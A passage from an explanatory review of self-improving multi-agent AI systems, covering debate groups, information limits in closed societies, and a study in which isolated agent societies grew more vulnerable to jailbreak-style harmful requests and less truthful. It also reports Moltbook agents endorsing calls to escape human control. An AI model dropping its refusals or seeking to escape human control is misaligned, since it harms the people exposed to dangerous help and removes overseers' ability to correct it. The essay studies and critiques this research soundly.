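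Some of the comparisons are easy to overinterpret. The Phi-3 group, for example, scored 58.8 percent with debate, while a model trained with the correct answers scored 51.8 percent answering alone. When a single model trained on the group's solutions also answered alone, it scored 50.2 percent, slightly below the model trained with the correct answers.

The experiment is nevertheless good evidence that variety within a group can delay a plateau. The copies began with identical parameters, and no outside agent supplied solutions, so the useful differences arose from their own training. The experiment doesn't show whether these differences can postpone the plateau indefinitely. R-Zero's solver also improved until round 4 but was much less accurate by round 15, so a five-round experiment would have missed the decline. The group also treats its majority answer as correct, so it can't correct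 a misconception that most of its members share.

In some newer systems, the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. Zhang and colleagues describe one, the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), in which the agents modify themselves and the process runs in stages to keep the standard steady enough to learn from. The review concludes that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems still depend on outside benchmarks and on tests that people designed.

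### Can a whole group be isolated?

Two agents who talk only to each other can learn a great deal at first. If one has read about plants and the other about chemistry, each can teach the other. But once they have exchanged everything they know, they can't learn anything new about the world by talking. The data processing inequality applies to the pair just as it does to one model, so neither agent can end up with more information about the world than the two had together at the start.

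Agents can stop learning from each other even before they reach that limit. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied two people who start with the same assumptions, receive different private information, and repeatedly tell each other how probable they think something is. Under their conditions the two always end up agreeing, but they may not have pooled what they know. Suppose each person privately tosses a coin, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each says 50 percent whatever their own coin shows, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although showing each other the coins would settle the question.

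Language models can exchange reasons and evidence as well as probabilities, so they may pool more of what they know. They can also keep working out the consequences of shared knowledge, as a closed group of mathematicians could for centuries. Adding members gives a group more knowledge to start with, but it doesn't let the group learn facts that none of its members can observe or deduce.

Most debates use copies of the same model, which start with the same knowledge because they learned from the same text. Their answers differ mainly by chance. Models from several companies would have more to exchange, though much of their training text would overlap.

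### A closed society that became less safe

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the 15-round run of R-Zero, argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents can't keep changing itself, stay isolated and remain safe all at once. Their explanation resembles the one for model collapse. Agents that train on their own conversations practise only the behaviours that come up in them, so they lose rare ones first, and these could include refusing an unusual dangerous request.

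The researchers tested two small closed systems of agents, all built on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries of their conversations in memory. Each system ran for 20 rounds.

After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, each combined with text designed to make a model comply. Attacks succeeded more and more often in both systems. In the reinforcement learning system, the average harmfulness of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The agents also did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The system with memory became vulnerable to attacks more slowly but became untruthful faster, perhaps because its summaries passed mistakes from one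 agent to another.

For the societies, Wang and colleagues measured safety and truthfulness but reported no test of general ability, such as mathematics or programming. A model that helps with a dangerous request may be as capable as one that refuses, or more so. The decline on TruthfulQA comes closer to a loss of ability, but a model can repeat more misconceptions and still get better at the tasks it practises. The results therefore don't show that the societies stopped improving. The 15-round run of R-Zero is better evidence that improvement can stop, because Wang and colleagues measured mathematical accuracy in that run and it fell.

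It is also unclear how much of the loss of safety came from isolation, because the study had no comparison group that went through similar training with outside feedback. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on ordinary, harmless examples from outside sources can weaken a model's refusals. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists both self-training and accumulated memories as ways self-modifying agents can lose their safety training. The common cause may be that a model forgets what it doesn't practise, whether or not it is isolated.

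The researchers' other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Agents there built up an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and some endorsed calls to escape human control. But Moltbook isn't a closed society, because people set up the agents, and one of the paper's examples begins with a provocative post by a user. The agents may also have been playing along with a joke, and changes in a conversation don't show that the agents' parameters have changed.

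The proof doesn't fully support the claim that a closed society must become unsafe. Under the data processing inequality, information about human values can't increase in isolation, but it can stay the same. Wang and colleagues derive a decline by assuming that behaviours fade when they don't appear in training. A society could prevent this by mixing old safety examples into every round, or by keeping a copy of its original members and rejecting any revision that behaves less safely. The researchers suggest comparing agents with the original model and undoing harmful changes, but they don't test this. Neither safeguard requires further contact with people, but both would only preserve the standards the agents started with. Comparison with the original model wouldn't detect a new kind of danger that the original didn't recognise.
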